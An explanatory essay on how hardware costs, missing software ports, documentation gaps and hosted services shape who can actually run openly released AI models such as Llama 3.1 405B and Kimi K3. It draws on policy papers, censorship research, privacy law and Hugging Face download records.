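# How difficulty of use limits access to released AI models

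## What a person needs in order to use a published model

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the numbers it learned in training. To use the model, a person needs suitable hardware, suitable software and the knowledge to load the weights. Friction is the money, time, skill and effort this takes. Researchers face it, as do people with harmful plans, so it affects both the benefits and the risks of a release.

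Kimi K3.1 Pro, a large Chinese model, is a current example. Moonshot AI made it available to customers through its service on 23 October 2026, according to the company's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, and released the weights in early November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone may now download its 2.8 trillion weights, but very few people own a machine that can run them.

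Writers on AI policy at first paid more attention to whether people could download a model than to whether they had the hardware to run it. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, placed releases on a scale of six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, open to other programs over the internet, downloadable, and fully open. At the downloadable level, the developer may still hold back parts such as the training data. A leak can move a model from one level to another, as when the weights of Stability AI's image generator Stable Diffusion leaked 12 days after the company began hosting it. Solaiman also noted, in only a few sentences, that people with ordinary consumer hardware cannot run a large downloadable model.

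*Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) is about the difference between availability and accessibility. A component is available once the developer has released it, but it is accessible only to people who have the means to use it. Access to a released component therefore varies from person to person.

### Weights, engines and hosts

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, a program called an inference engine carries out a long series of calculations with the model's weights. vLLM and SGLang are two free inference engines. The calculations usually run on GPUs, chips that do many multiplications at once and have their own fast memory. The weights need to be in that memory for the model to run quickly, so when they don't fit on one GPU, the engine splits the model across several.

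An engine has to fit the model's architecture, the sequence of operations that its designers chose. Kimi K3, the July 2026 model from which Moonshot AI trained K3.1 Pro, has an unusual architecture. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) says that "most of a serving stack's assumptions break somewhere". The SGLang engine had a working version on launch day because its developers had built it with Moonshot AI and the chip maker NVIDIA.

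Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits so that the model takes up less memory. Developers have commonly trained models with 16 or 32 bits per weight, and users often run them with 8 or 4. The rounding lowers the model's quality somewhat, by an amount that depends on the method and the task. CoreWeave, a company that rents out GPUs, describes the loss as minor and often imperceptible, though it has a commercial incentive to describe it favorably.

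People who don't want to do this work can use a hosted service. A company runs the model on its own computers, and customers send text to the model through a web page or an API, which lets one program use another. They usually pay by the token.

### Four difficulties

Hardware is the most visible difficulty, and the easiest to put a figure on.

A person also needs software that can run the model. If Moonshot AI had published Kimi K3 without warning, its first users would have had to use whatever code came with the weights until somebody adapted an engine such as vLLM. Even with advance notice, the tools were rough. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) says that only Docker images worked at launch, "because of complicated dependencies". A Docker image packages a program with everything it relies on, and people who wanted to install the parts separately had to wait. The software must also support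 the user's chip. TechNode reported that Huawei had announced support for K3.1 Pro on its own processors through versions of two existing engines. Without such work, the owner of a Huawei machine could not have used those engines.

A private dependency is software, data or infrastructure that published code needs but only the developer has. Companies write code for their own systems, so it may call internal libraries throughout. An outsider can read such code but may be unable to run it.

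Without good documentation, a person can have all of a model's files and still not know how to use them. Developers normally publish a model card, a page that describes the model and how to run it, and a good card contains facts that few users would guess. On the card for *Kimi K3*, Moonshot AI warns that in a conversation with several turns, the user's program must send back the model's earlier reasoning as well as its earlier answers. A programmer who had not read this could easily leave the reasoning out, and might then blame the model for the results.

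### How much memory a model takes

The memory for the weights follows from one multiplication:

memory for weights = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A byte is 8 bits, so a 16-bit weight takes 2 bytes, an 8-bit weight takes 1 and a 4-bit weight takes half a byte. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in July 2024, has 405 billion parameters. It was one of the two strongest open-weight models that Solaiman and colleagues compared in early 2025. They use NVIDIA's H100, which has 80 GB of memory, as their standard GPU.

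| Bits per weight | Memory for weights | 80 GB GPUs for weights alone | 80 GB GPUs with 123 GB of cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 810 GB | 11 | 12 |
| 8 | 405 GB | 6 | 7 |
| 4 | 203 GB | 3 | 5 |

The last column allows for the key-value cache. As a model reads a text, it computes for every token a set of numbers, called keys and values, that it will consult when it handles later tokens. The engine stores them so as not to compute them again. Raschka gives the size of the cache as a product:

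2 × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number × layers × tokens × simultaneous requests

The 2 stands for one key and one value. Heads and layers are repeated units inside the model, and the head dimension is the length of each key or value. The length of the text matters to a user because the cache grows in proportion to it. Llama 3.1 405B accepts up to 128,000 tokens, and Solaiman and colleagues put the cache for an input of that length at 123 GB. With 810 GB of weights, the total is 933 GB. Eleven GPUs hold 880 GB and twelve hold 960 GB, so the model needs twelve.

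That cache figure was out of date when they used it, because Meta had cut the number of key-value heads from 16 to 8 after the release. ApX's calculator now gives 504 KB of cache per token, or about 66 GB for the longest input. The old figure was twice that, 132 GB, or 123 binary gigabytes (2³⁰ bytes each). The corrected total is 876 GB. Eleven GPUs would hold it with only 4 GB to spare for everything else the engine needs, so twelve is still the realistic number.

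Meta's change is also a small example of poor documentation. In *Num KV heads changed from 16 to 8?*, the user keremturgutlu complained that several models fine-tuned from the old weights no longer fitted the new version, and asked for an explanation. The reply pointed to the old files but did not explain the change.

Manufacturers commonly sell these GPUs in servers of eight, so in practice hardware requirements rise in larger steps than the table suggests. The model fits in one server at 8 bits, but at 16 bits it needs two, with a fast connection between them and an engine set up to split the work. The vLLM team (2024) therefore recommended the 8-bit version to anyone with a single server. NVIDIA engineers fitted the 4-bit version on two GPUs, which must have had more than 80 GB of memory each, because that version needs more than the 160 GB that two H100s hold.

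Solaiman and colleagues estimate that the GPUs alone cost $200,000 for 8-bit use and $300,000 for 16-bit use, at about $25,000 per H100. Electricity costs much less, about $8,700 a year to run eight GPUs continuously at average US rates.

Kimi K3, a current model, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 TB at 4 bits each. A user on Moonshot AI's Hugging Face page calculated that the published files total about 1.56 TB, because some of the weights stay at 16 bits and 4-bit formats also store scaling factors. Only 104 billion of the parameters are used to compute any one token. This reduces computation but saves hardly any memory, because the next token may use different parameters and the engine has to keep them all readily accessible. vLLM's developers name eight NVIDIA B300 GPUs, or eight comparable AMD GPUs, as the easiest way to run the model. For the older H200, NVIDIA's *Kimi-K3*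 guide specifies a cluster of 32. A user following that guide can expect the download to take several hours and the first start to take tens of minutes.

Quantization helps less with Kimi K3 than it did with Llama. Meta trained Llama at 16 bits, so users could shrink it to a quarter of its size by converting it to 4 bits. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3 to work at 4 bits and published it that way, so converting it to 4 bits doesn't make it smaller, as one commenter on Hugging Face explained to another. Users who want a smaller file have to go below 4 bits and accept a greater loss of quality.

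### The variables in *Beyond Release*

Memory is one of several factors that determine access, which Solaiman and colleagues group along three axes: resourcing (whether people can obtain and pay for the computing), technical usability (whether they can operate what they have obtained), and utility (whether the system does anything they need). For each axis, they go through the parts of a system one by one.

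| Part of the system | Resourcing | Technical usability | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Acquiring infrastructure; storage and hosting costs; inference costs; costs of adapting the model | User interfaces; functions such as remote APIs; ability to fine-tune; personal eligibility; assisting tools, libraries, courses and frameworks; technical skill; latency | Languages; modalities (text, images, sound, video); context length; maximum output; knowledge cutoff |
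| Code | Access to libraries | Technical skill; legibility and quality of documentation | Reproducibility |
| Training data | Storage and hosting ability | Technical skill; types of access and eligibility | Sensitive data |
| Licence | | Customised or permissive terms | |
| Documentation | | | Comprehensiveness |

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Inference is running a finished model, latency is the delay before it answers, and context length is the longest input it accepts. Personal eligibility covers rules on users' age or country.

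Hardware falls entirely under resourcing, and missing tools fall entirely under technical usability. Documentation falls under two axes, one covering how readable the code is and the other how complete the written record is. Private dependencies fall under "access to libraries", which Solaiman and colleagues group with costs, although a user can't buy a library that its owner won't sell.

Some published code depends on libraries that only one organisation has, and Solaiman and colleagues write that it is "largely unrunnable" without them. They count this as a risk because other scientists cannot reproduce the work. They also count it as a benefit because malicious actors cannot reproduce it either, though a developer cannot get this protection without the harm to science. The paper's entry on libraries gives no example and does not say how long a determined outsider would need to write a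 substitute for the missing library. If that takes a weekend, the harm and the protection are both small. The entry also covers only code. If the weights are public too and another engine can load them, a private library in the developer's code does not keep anyone from running the model.

Much of the list affects malicious and legitimate users alike. Solaiman and colleagues note that high costs can deter malicious users but also shut out researchers with small budgets. A layperson cannot mount a sophisticated attack without first learning how, but attackers can learn from the same free courses and tools as everyone else. A simple chat window lets a doctor or a would-be bomb maker use a model without programming experience. The framework is a useful checklist of obstacles, but it contains almost no measurements other than cost figures. Readers therefore cannot use it to determine how many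 people a given obstacle stops, or whether a developer should rely on that obstacle when deciding on a release.

### What a hosted service changes

The cost figures show how much difference hosting makes. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek v3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, needs eight H200 GPUs. These cost about $32,000 each, or about $256,000 in total, not including the server.

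The memory figures printed beside this estimate are about double what they should be. Solaiman and colleagues give the size of the model as 1.3 TB in its original 8-bit form and 2.5 TB at 16 bits. DeepSeek's model card gives 671 billion parameters, which at one byte each make 671 GB, and the programmer Simon Willison (2024) measured the published files at 687.9 GB. The error comes from a post that Solaiman and colleagues cite, *Deploying DeepSeek V3 on Kubernetes* (Poulopoulos and White, 2025), which calculates 2.5 TB from 4 bytes per parameter, then halves that for the 8-bit version instead of quartering it. The hardware estimate still holds, because eight H200s have 1,128 GB of memory in total, enough for 688 GB of weights but not for 1.3 TB. vLLM's instructions, *DeepSeek V3*, also use eight H200s as the default configuration.

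In early 2025, DeepSeek's own hosted service charged $1.10 per million output tokens for the same model, and less for input. The price of the eight GPUs would have bought about 233 billion output tokens, enough for a person to generate a million a day for more than six centuries. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is far larger and far more capable, costs $10 per million output tokens and $2 per million input tokens (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

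Hosts can charge so little because their customers share hardware. As Raschka explains, a server needs only one loaded copy of the weights for all its current requests, and each request adds only its own cache. A single user who rents the hardware doesn't get this saving. Solaiman and colleagues price eight rented GPUs for Llama 3.1 405B at $66 an hour, or about $578,000 for a year of continuous use. A request with 500 tokens of input and 100 of output took about five seconds, so it cost roughly 9 cents. Two thousand of these, sent one after another, would cost about $183. (Solaiman and colleagues print $18.34 for this volume of input, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) At the hosted prices they list, the same work costs about $8.

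Hosting also removes most of the other difficulties, since the company has already found the tools and worked out the settings. The customer needs an account and a means of payment.

In exchange, the customer has to go through the company that hosts the model. Solaiman and colleagues point out that a host can identify its users, monitor what they send, limit how much they use and block them at any time. They cite OpenAI's shutdown of a sentry gun that its builder had connected to ChatGPT. A host can also refuse particular requests or change the model without notice. A host may choose to do none of this, because monitoring customers costs money. Customers with confidential material also have reason to dislike being monitored.

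This control is further limited for open-weight models because companies other than the developer can host them. In early 2025, outside companies offered both Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek v3, so a customer rejected by one could try another. Anyone with $256,000 for GPUs could also run DeepSeek v3 without a company monitoring their use.

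## Theory: when inconvenience works as a barrier and when it does not

In early 2025, $256,000 of GPUs was far beyond most individuals' means and a minor expense for a large company. Whether a difficulty keeps someone out depends on their means and on how much they want the model. A simple rule covers both:

a person uses the model if its value to them > shared cost + own cost

A model's value to a person is what it offers beyond their best alternative. Someone who can get nearly the same answers from an ordinary chatbot will not spend a weekend installing a new model.

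A barrier is shared if one person can remove it for everybody. One example is the lack of a port, a version of the model adapted to other software or hardware. Once somebody publishes a working port, nobody else has to write one. Per-user barriers are things each person has to pay for or do themselves, such as buying a GPU or learning to install software. They remain however many other people have already overcome them.

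### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose 10,000 people are interested in a newly published model. Of these, 9,980 would spend up to 5 hours getting it to work, and 20 enthusiasts would spend up to 200. Porting the model takes 100 hours, and installing it takes 2 more. A person working alone therefore needs 102 hours, so only the 20 enthusiasts can use the model. Once one of them publishes the port, everybody else needs only 2 hours, so all 10,000 can use it.

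Now suppose that the software already works but each user needs $5,000 of hardware, which 300 of the 10,000 would pay for. Even if the first buyer publishes a complete description of the machine, the 9,700 people who wouldn't pay that much are no closer to owning one. The number of users rises only as the price falls or people become willing to pay more. There might be 900 users at $2,500 and 2,500 users at $1,250.

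The table shows what happens when the amounts change or both kinds of barrier are present. The last row covers the case where only 2 of the 20 enthusiasts would pay for the hardware.

| What the model requires | Users before anyone publishes a port | Users afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hours of porting, 2 hours of installation | 20 | 10,000 |
| 100 hours of porting, 6 hours of installation | 20 | 20 |
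| 300 hours of porting, 2 hours of installation | 0 | 10,000 |
| 100 hours of porting, 2 hours of installation, $5,000 of hardware | 2 | 300 |

A shared barrier falls suddenly because it depends on a single event, and the most motivated contributor determines when it happens. A developer could therefore learn almost nothing about how long the barrier will last from a survey finding that 99.8% of interested people would give up within an afternoon. Per-user barriers fall gradually because people differ in what they can afford and what they know how to do, so each drop in price or gain in skill lets in a few more people.

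A port may help nobody if it still leaves each user too much work, as with the 6-hour installation. The 300-hour port is too much for any one enthusiast, but two could do 150 hours each. Even the casual users could write the 100-hour port if 34 of them gave 3 hours each, although programming work can rarely be divided so evenly.

A company or a criminal group that writes a port might prefer to keep it private. Suppose each of the 20 enthusiasts has a 10% chance of writing and publishing one, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only two of them can afford the hardware, the chance falls to 1 − 0.9², or 19%. Expensive hardware can therefore prolong a software problem by reducing the number of people who could solve it.

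With a hosted service, none of the 10,000 would need to spend the $5,000, though they would have to accept the host's checks.

### Records that are public but hard to find

In the 1980s, American courts considered a similar question about public records. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the rap sheet of a businessman, Charles Medico. A rap sheet lists a person's arrests, charges, convictions and sentences, and the FBI kept them on more than 24 million people. The journalists argued that Medico had almost no privacy left to protect, because court records already documented most such events.

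In *U. S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989), the U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument and allowed the FBI to withhold the file. The Court saw "a vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerized summary in one place. It adopted the government lawyers' term for the difficulty of such a search, "practical obscurity". It pointed out that the government would not have needed to spend money compiling the files if the information had been freely available. Computers also preserved facts that people would otherwise have forgotten long before the subject turned 80, when the FBI discarded a rap sheet.

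Searching the courthouses is a per-user barrier as long as each searcher keeps the results private. The FBI had already done the search, so releasing its summary would have removed the barrier for everyone, as the Court recognised. Under the Freedom of Information Act, the requester's identity makes no difference, so a file open to CBS would also have been open to Medico's neighbors, employers and landlords.

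The decision is good legal authority for treating difficulty of access as worth protecting. It supports relying on difficulty alone less strongly, because by 1989 the law protected the compilation. The FBI held it and could refuse to release it. Once a programmer has posted a port on a public website and others have copied it, no single holder can block access in the same way.

Surden (2007) developed a general theory of this kind of protection in *Structural Rights in Privacy*. A fence is an explicit constraint, because somebody built it to keep people out. A latent structural constraint is a difficulty that nobody designed, but that prevents some behavior because of the current state of technology. Surden's main example is the social security numbers scattered through paper court files. A snoop had to visit the records office, ask a clerk for the files and read through thousands of pages.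 Few people did, and lawmakers had no pressing reason to forbid it.

Most of the friction around AI models is latent in this sense. A private dependency, for example, is usually a side effect of a company's own convenience. Surden argues that policymakers easily overlook such protection because no statute mentions it. They should therefore ask which constraints a new technology will weaken, and decide whether to add a law or another safeguard before it spreads. Surden also observes that these constraints block harmless and desirable behavior as well as harmful behavior. High hardware costs, for instance, can exclude researchers.

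Surden describes the loss of such protection as gradual in one passage and as sudden in several others. Both can be right, because some barriers are shared and others apply to each user separately. When a court puts searchable documents on its website, it removes the difficulty of searching for everyone at once. In another of Surden's examples, people sequence a stranger's DNA to learn about their risk of disease. Each of them has to pay for the sequencing, so the protection weakens as the price falls. Surden explains the sudden losses by arguing that structural constraints tend to be binary, either preventing a behavior or leaving it unhindered. This explanation fits a missing software port much better than it fits the price of a GPU.

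### Friction that deters most people

The best measurements of how people respond to friction come from research on internet censorship. China's Great Firewall blocks many foreign websites, but people can get around it with a VPN, a service that passes their traffic through a computer elsewhere. In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts argues that the firewall works like a tax on information. Users have to find a VPN, pay for it and perhaps read instructions in a foreign language, and most decide to spend their time on something else.

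Roberts analysed a 2015 survey of urban residents in China. Sixty percent had used the internet, and 52% of those users, or about 31% of all respondents, knew that the firewall existed and could be bypassed. Only 5% of respondents had ever bypassed it, or roughly one in six of those who knew it was possible. The others generally said that they didn't know how or had no reason to, and fear of punishment was not their main motive.

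Daily use of Twitter shows the same pattern. In 2014, about 1.7% of internet users in Hong Kong, where the site was open, posted on it each day, compared with 0.2% in mainland China, where the government blocked it. This is weaker evidence about friction, because mainland users also had Sina Weibo, a similar Chinese service, and many might have preferred it even without the block.

VPNs already existed, so other people had solved the shared part of the problem. Each user still faced a modest burden, which was enough to keep most people out. The worked example therefore overestimates uptake, because it assumes that everyone who would spend 5 hours will use a model that needs 2. Many people never hear of an available tool or never bother with it.

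Friction deters people most when they have easy alternatives. Roberts describes ordinary demand for information as elastic, meaning that a small increase in difficulty makes people switch to something else. During a crisis, people need particular news and will go to much more trouble to get it. The same should hold for AI models. A person who wants help with an email can use dozens of them and will abandon one that fails to install, but a criminal who needs something that only one model will do has a reason to keep trying.

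*How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (Hobbs and Roberts, 2018) describes how friction can backfire. When a government suddenly blocks something that people are used to reading, some of them learn to evade the block and can then use the same tools to reach material that the government had censored for years. Running a released AI model also takes skills that each user has to learn, but those skills carry over, so someone who learned to run an earlier open-weight model already knows much of what they need for the next one.

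The comparison with censorship has limits. The Chinese government operates its firewall continuously, while a developer who publishes a model usually wants people to use it and may help them. A censor can also tolerate some people getting through. Roberts argues that the firewall serves the government well because it separates a skeptical minority from the wider public. The firewall still achieves that if 5% of people get around it, but the same rate could be a serious failure if the aim were to keep a dangerous capability from everyone who might misuse it.

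### Secrecy as a security measure

Security engineers have long warned against protection that depends on others not knowing how something works. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should remain safe even if the enemy captured the system. Its safety should rest on the key, a short secret that its users can easily change. Everyone who uses a cipher shares its design, so a single captured machine or informer can expose all of its users, and replacing the design may take years.

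A secret design and a missing port are both shared barriers. The missing port is arguably the weaker one, because no key protects the model once someone writes the port. The developer cannot change or take back weights that people have already downloaded.

The principle still allows secrecy as an extra layer of protection. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019) notes that researchers disagree about its value. Some think that open research helps defenders more, while others think that it helps attackers more. The paper adds that secrecy may be unnecessary for keeping data private, but that people in the field reportedly consider it crucial for blocking spam. A likely reason is that the operator of a spam filter can change its rules as soon as spammers work them out, so even brief secrecy is useful. A model's developer, however, cannot change copies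 that people have already downloaded.

### Release practices and the access ratchet

Ovadya and Whittlestone's paper is mostly about research on synthetic media (images, audio, video and text that software has generated or altered). They connect what a researcher releases with who could misuse it. Finished software is useful to people with few technical skills, and to people with little motivation, such as those who hack or deceive for fun. Code, data and trained models help people who have some skill but no expert researchers working for them. Even the idea that a technique could serve a crime may help someone who had not thought of it.

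Under this scheme, a port with a simple installer changes who can misuse a release, because it turns weights that only a competent programmer could use into something close to finished software. Ovadya and Whittlestone describe this happening with synthetic faces. Skilled people could generate fairly convincing ones for well over a year before websites began offering them to everyone at the press of a button. Fake accounts had often used photographs of real people, which investigators could trace with an image search. Generated faces served the same purpose but could not be traced that way.

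That fit with existing schemes, which the authors call "slottability", varies by user. A gang that already runs telephone scams has callers, victims' numbers and a way to collect the money, so it needs only the cloned voice, while a newcomer also has to set up everything else.

The barrier lasted longer in Ovadya and Whittlestone's other main example, Face2Face, a technique for changing a person's expression in a video. It had existed for three years without anyone turning it into an easy-to-use product. Its inventors had kept their code private, and programmers with the right skills had plenty of other work. Ovadya and Whittlestone conclude that the lack of a product made harmful use "vastly less likely". This is plausible, although face-swapping tools were available and may have reduced demand for Face2Face.

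*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) describes a case at the opposite extreme. Google researchers withheld the code for a method of copying artistic styles because they feared misuse, but one person rebuilt the method and published it 11 days later. Two cases are too few to establish a typical delay, but the contrast fits the model, in which the protection lasts until somebody capable becomes interested enough to do the work.

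Ovadya and Whittlestone call the general process an "access ratchet", because wider access to a technology is hard to reverse. The term fits shared barriers well, since nobody can reliably recall a port that thousands of people have copied. Per-user barriers, however, can rise again, for example when a shortage makes GPUs more expensive or a host closes an account. Ovadya and Whittlestone also warn that some researchers may publish even when others agree not to. This is a serious problem for a shared barrier, because a single publication is enough to end it.

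### Falling costs and the lead of rich developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, supply a theory of the slower process. They study the cost of training a model, and write its performance p as

p = fₐ(fₕ(i))

Here i is the money a developer spends on computing. The function fₕ converts this money into a number of calculations, and fₐ converts the calculations into performance. Both functions improve over time, as chips become cheaper and training methods become more efficient.

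The improvement lowers the cost of a given level of performance and raises the performance that a given budget can buy. The paper calls these the access effect and the performance effect. If a capability appears only above a certain level of performance, large developers reach it first, companies with moderate budgets follow, and eventually individuals and small research groups can afford it too. By then, the large developers have moved further ahead.

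By their figures, the price of the computing needed to train an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Two trends they cite nearly account for the drop. AI chip performance per dollar doubled about every two years, a factor of 4 over the period. Better algorithms halved the required computation every nine months, a factor of about 40. Together, these trends give a reduction of about 160 times, compared with an actual fall of at least 200 times.

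Training is a barrier for each user in this model because of an initial assumption that each group can use only what it trains itself. The paper later relaxes that assumption and points out that publishing an AI model's weights spreads its capabilities immediately and irreversibly. After a release, therefore, the developer has already paid for training, which may cost many millions of dollars, and each user pays only to run the AI model.

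The access effect also applies to running costs, though somewhat differently. Cheaper chips help anyone who wants to run a particular published model. Better training methods don't make that model cheaper to run, because its weights are fixed, but they may produce a smaller model that performs equally well. People can use the smaller model instead unless they need the original, in which case they have to wait for cheaper hardware or better quantization.

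Pilz and colleagues see an opportunity in the gap between rich and poor users. While a capability is still spreading, the leading developers can use their stronger models to prepare defenses, for example by finding security flaws before others exploit them. A barrier that falls slowly gives them time to do this. But Pilz and colleagues warn that a stronger model may be little help where attacking is much easier than defending, as is likely in biotechnology.

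### Who is kept out

The table applies the distinction to three kinds of user. A casual user has little skill and will spend little time or money. A skilled user can write and repair software but has a small budget. A well-funded group can buy hardware and hire programmers.

| Barrier | Kind | Casual user | Skilled user | Well-funded group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No port for available software or hardware | Shared | Kept out until someone publishes one | Delayed | Delayed, usually for less time |
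| Missing instructions | Shared | Kept out until someone publishes a guide | Delayed | Delayed |
| Private dependency | Shared, if an outsider can replace it | Kept out until someone publishes a substitute | Delayed, or kept out if the substitute is expensive | Delayed |
| Complicated installation | Per-user | Often kept out | Able to use the model | Able to use the model |
| Expensive hardware | Per-user | Kept out unless a host offers the model | Kept out unless a host offers the model | Able to use the model |

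No barrier in the table permanently stops a well-funded group. How much this matters depends on the harm. Fraud and harassment grow with the number of people who take part, so even a tedious installation may prevent much of both. If one competent group could cause a catastrophe, keeping out thousands of casual users does little to reduce the danger.

Suppose, in the worked example, that one interested person in 1,000 would misuse the model. The expected number of misusers is then 0.02 among the 20 users without the port and 10 among the 10,000 with it, so publishing the port multiplies the expected number by 500. This assumes that people with harmful plans are no more persistent than anyone else. If they are much more persistent, some of them may already be among the 20, in which case the missing port did not keep them out.

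## User reports and download records: who runs released models

Nobody keeps a register of the people who run open-weight models, so researchers rely on the traces users leave, such as forum posts, download logs and servers found by scanning the internet. Much of this evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Each model there has a page with its files, model card, discussion board and download count.

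### What users complain about

r/LocalLLaMA is a forum on Reddit for people who run AI models on their own computers. Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026), in *Open AI in the Wild*, collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments that members wrote there between March 2023 and January 2025. A program sorted the posts into 56 topics. The researchers chose 23 topics that bore on their questions and took the posts with the most comments. The first author then read these discussions and labelled the themes in them, and the team met regularly to go over the labels. No second person coded the material independently, so it is hard to know how much the labels depend on one reader.

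Lee and colleagues give inconsistent figures for their sample size. The methods section first reports 134 posts and 2,270 comments, and then 124 posts and 14,813 comments. The posts listed by topic in an appendix add up to 132. The difference in posts hardly matters, but one comment total is more than six times the other. The smaller one may cover only the comments that received a label, though they don't say so. Readers therefore can't turn the paper's counts of complaints into percentages.

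Installation was a common complaint. One member who tried Ollama, a popular program for running models at home, found that it had no Windows version and had to be started from a command line, and called the experience "a usability nightmare". The software members needed was scattered across many projects, and a new version of an inference engine sometimes stopped older model files from working.

Members also complained about cost, but their estimates differed widely. One calculated that an Apple M4 laptop would have to run a small model continuously for six years to break even with buying the same output from OpenAI. Another had processed 8 billion tokens at home for $20 of electricity, when the cheapest hosted service would have charged $400. The first estimate included the price of the machine, while the second included only the electricity. Cost is a much lower barrier for someone who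 already owns a good graphics card than for someone who has to buy one.

Many members thought open-weight models were less capable than the best closed ones, especially in languages other than English and Chinese. A Finnish speaker knew of only one open-weight model that was good at Finnish. It had over 300 billion parameters, so that person would have needed expensive hardware to get good performance.

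To reduce noise, Lee and colleagues left out posts about operating-system problems and particular consumer hardware. This was reasonable in a study of what members mean by openness, but it removed many of the posts in which people describe being stuck. The study is good evidence that these difficulties exist, but weak evidence of how common they are.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) provide better counts in *When Models Meet Users*. They read 662 discussion threads from the Hugging Face pages of 38 models. Half the threads were about general language models and half about multimodal models, which also handle images or sound. Two people labelled the threads separately and mostly agreed. A thread could have more than one label.

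| Subject of the thread | Language models | Multimodal models | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to download | 69 | 16 | 85 |
| Calling the model from code | 21 | 40 | 61 |
| Setting the model up on a computer or server | 25 | 35 | 60 |
| Documentation | 17 | 26 | 43 |
| Example code | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| GPU or memory use | 13 | 14 | 27 |

Most of the threads about permission concerned Meta's Llama models, which people could download only after Meta approved their application. Some applicants waited for days. Meta rejected one without giving a reason, and the applicant suspected that the words "independent researcher" on the form were the cause. Meta chose to require approval, so the requirement is a condition of the release rather than a difficulty of running the model.

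Software trouble came up much more often than lack of memory, but this does not show that hardware is the smaller barrier. More than half of the 38 models had roughly eight billion parameters or fewer, and Liu and colleagues considered only models with at least 50 threads. A person who reads that a model needs eight data-center GPUs usually has no reason to start a thread about it.

### Why some people persist

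The members of r/LocalLLaMA could have used ChatGPT, and many did for some tasks, but they also ran models at home to get what a hosted service didn't give them. One used a model in therapy and had to keep patients' words private. Others had built programs on a hosted model, and the programs stopped working when the company changed the model without notice. People who enjoyed experimenting liked being able to run a model all night without a bill.

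Another group wanted output that hosted services refuse to produce. Its members shared "uncensored" versions of models, which other users had trained further not to refuse requests, and used them for horror stories and erotic role-play. They generally thought the risk of misuse was low and argued that criminals would exist with or without open-weight models.

Difficulty of use therefore probably drives away people with an easy substitute first, as censorship does. Those who stay are more likely to have confidential data or requests that a host would refuse. Most of the refused requests that Lee and colleagues describe are harmless or a matter of taste. But a person planning a crime has the same reason to avoid a host, and the study doesn't show how many members, if any, were in that position.

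### How one person's work reaches others

Lee and colleagues found a recurring sequence in the forum's projects, in which a member posts something useful but incomplete, others point out what is missing, and some of them supply it.

WizardVicunaLM is their clearest example. A member trained a language model with a new method and published it, but could not afford to train larger versions. Commenters asked for other sizes. Several people then donated computing power, trained versions with 7, 13 and 30 billion parameters, and published them in quantized formats that fit on ordinary machines. In another case, the developer of PocketPal, an app for running models on a phone, published its code after commenters showed interest. When frequent changes to the inference engine llama.cpp caused trouble, one experienced member started KoboldCpp, a separate version that gave more attention to stability.

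Few members did this sort of work. The first author labelled 100 comments as requests for more detail about a project and 23 as requests for a tutorial, but only 9 as offers of help and 5 as offers of computing power or money. One of llama.cpp's developers complained that the project was "chronically understaffed" while plenty of people were training models. This is roughly what one would expect when many people face the same barrier, because the work of a few contributors can be enough for everyone else.

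The sample may make the process look more reliable than it is. Because the researchers picked the posts with the most comments, they mostly saw projects that had attracted attention. A member who published half a tool and got two replies would rarely appear in the sample. The study also doesn't measure how long the gaps lasted, so it can't be used to predict when volunteers will finish a port.

Download records show how many people benefit from this work. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) used Hugging Face's internal logs of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For many of their results, they ignored downloads of models more than a year old, because automatic software keeps fetching old models that hardly anyone uses.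 For example, the vLLM project's testing system regularly downloads a small model to check that the engine works.

Among models created in the year to August 2025, more than 22% of downloads went to three groups that mainly repackage other people's models. The largest, lmstudio-community, prepares files for LM Studio, a desktop program with a graphical interface. This group alone had 16.4% of downloads, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek, the most popular original developer. The other two groups prepare models for Apple computers and for a popular image-making program. Quantized models rose from 1.1% of all downloads in 2023 to 12.2% in 2025.

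Each of those conversions removed a barrier that many users faced. If a developer publishes weights in a form that only specialists can load, most ordinary users will probably get the model from someone else.

### A rising mean and a flat median

Longpre and colleagues also tracked the size of the models that people download.

| Year of download | Mean parameters | Median parameters |
|---|---|---|
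| 2023 | 827 million | 326 million |
| 2025 | 20.8 billion | 406 million |

The mean size of downloaded models grew 25-fold in two years, mostly after 2024, when it was still 1.76 billion parameters. The median, which half of downloads fall below, grew by only a quarter.

A few very large models are enough to produce this pattern. If 97 of every 100 downloads were of a model with 400 million parameters and the other three were of DeepSeek v3, with 671 billion, the mean would be 20.5 billion and the median 400 million, which is very close to the real figures for 2025. The real downloads were more varied, but DeepSeek's R1, which is the same size as v3, had 2.8% of the downloads of models created in the year to August 2025, and v3 had another 1.0%. Those percentages cover a somewhat different set of downloads from the yearly means, so the comparison is inexact, but they suggest that DeepSeek's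 very large models account for much of the rise.

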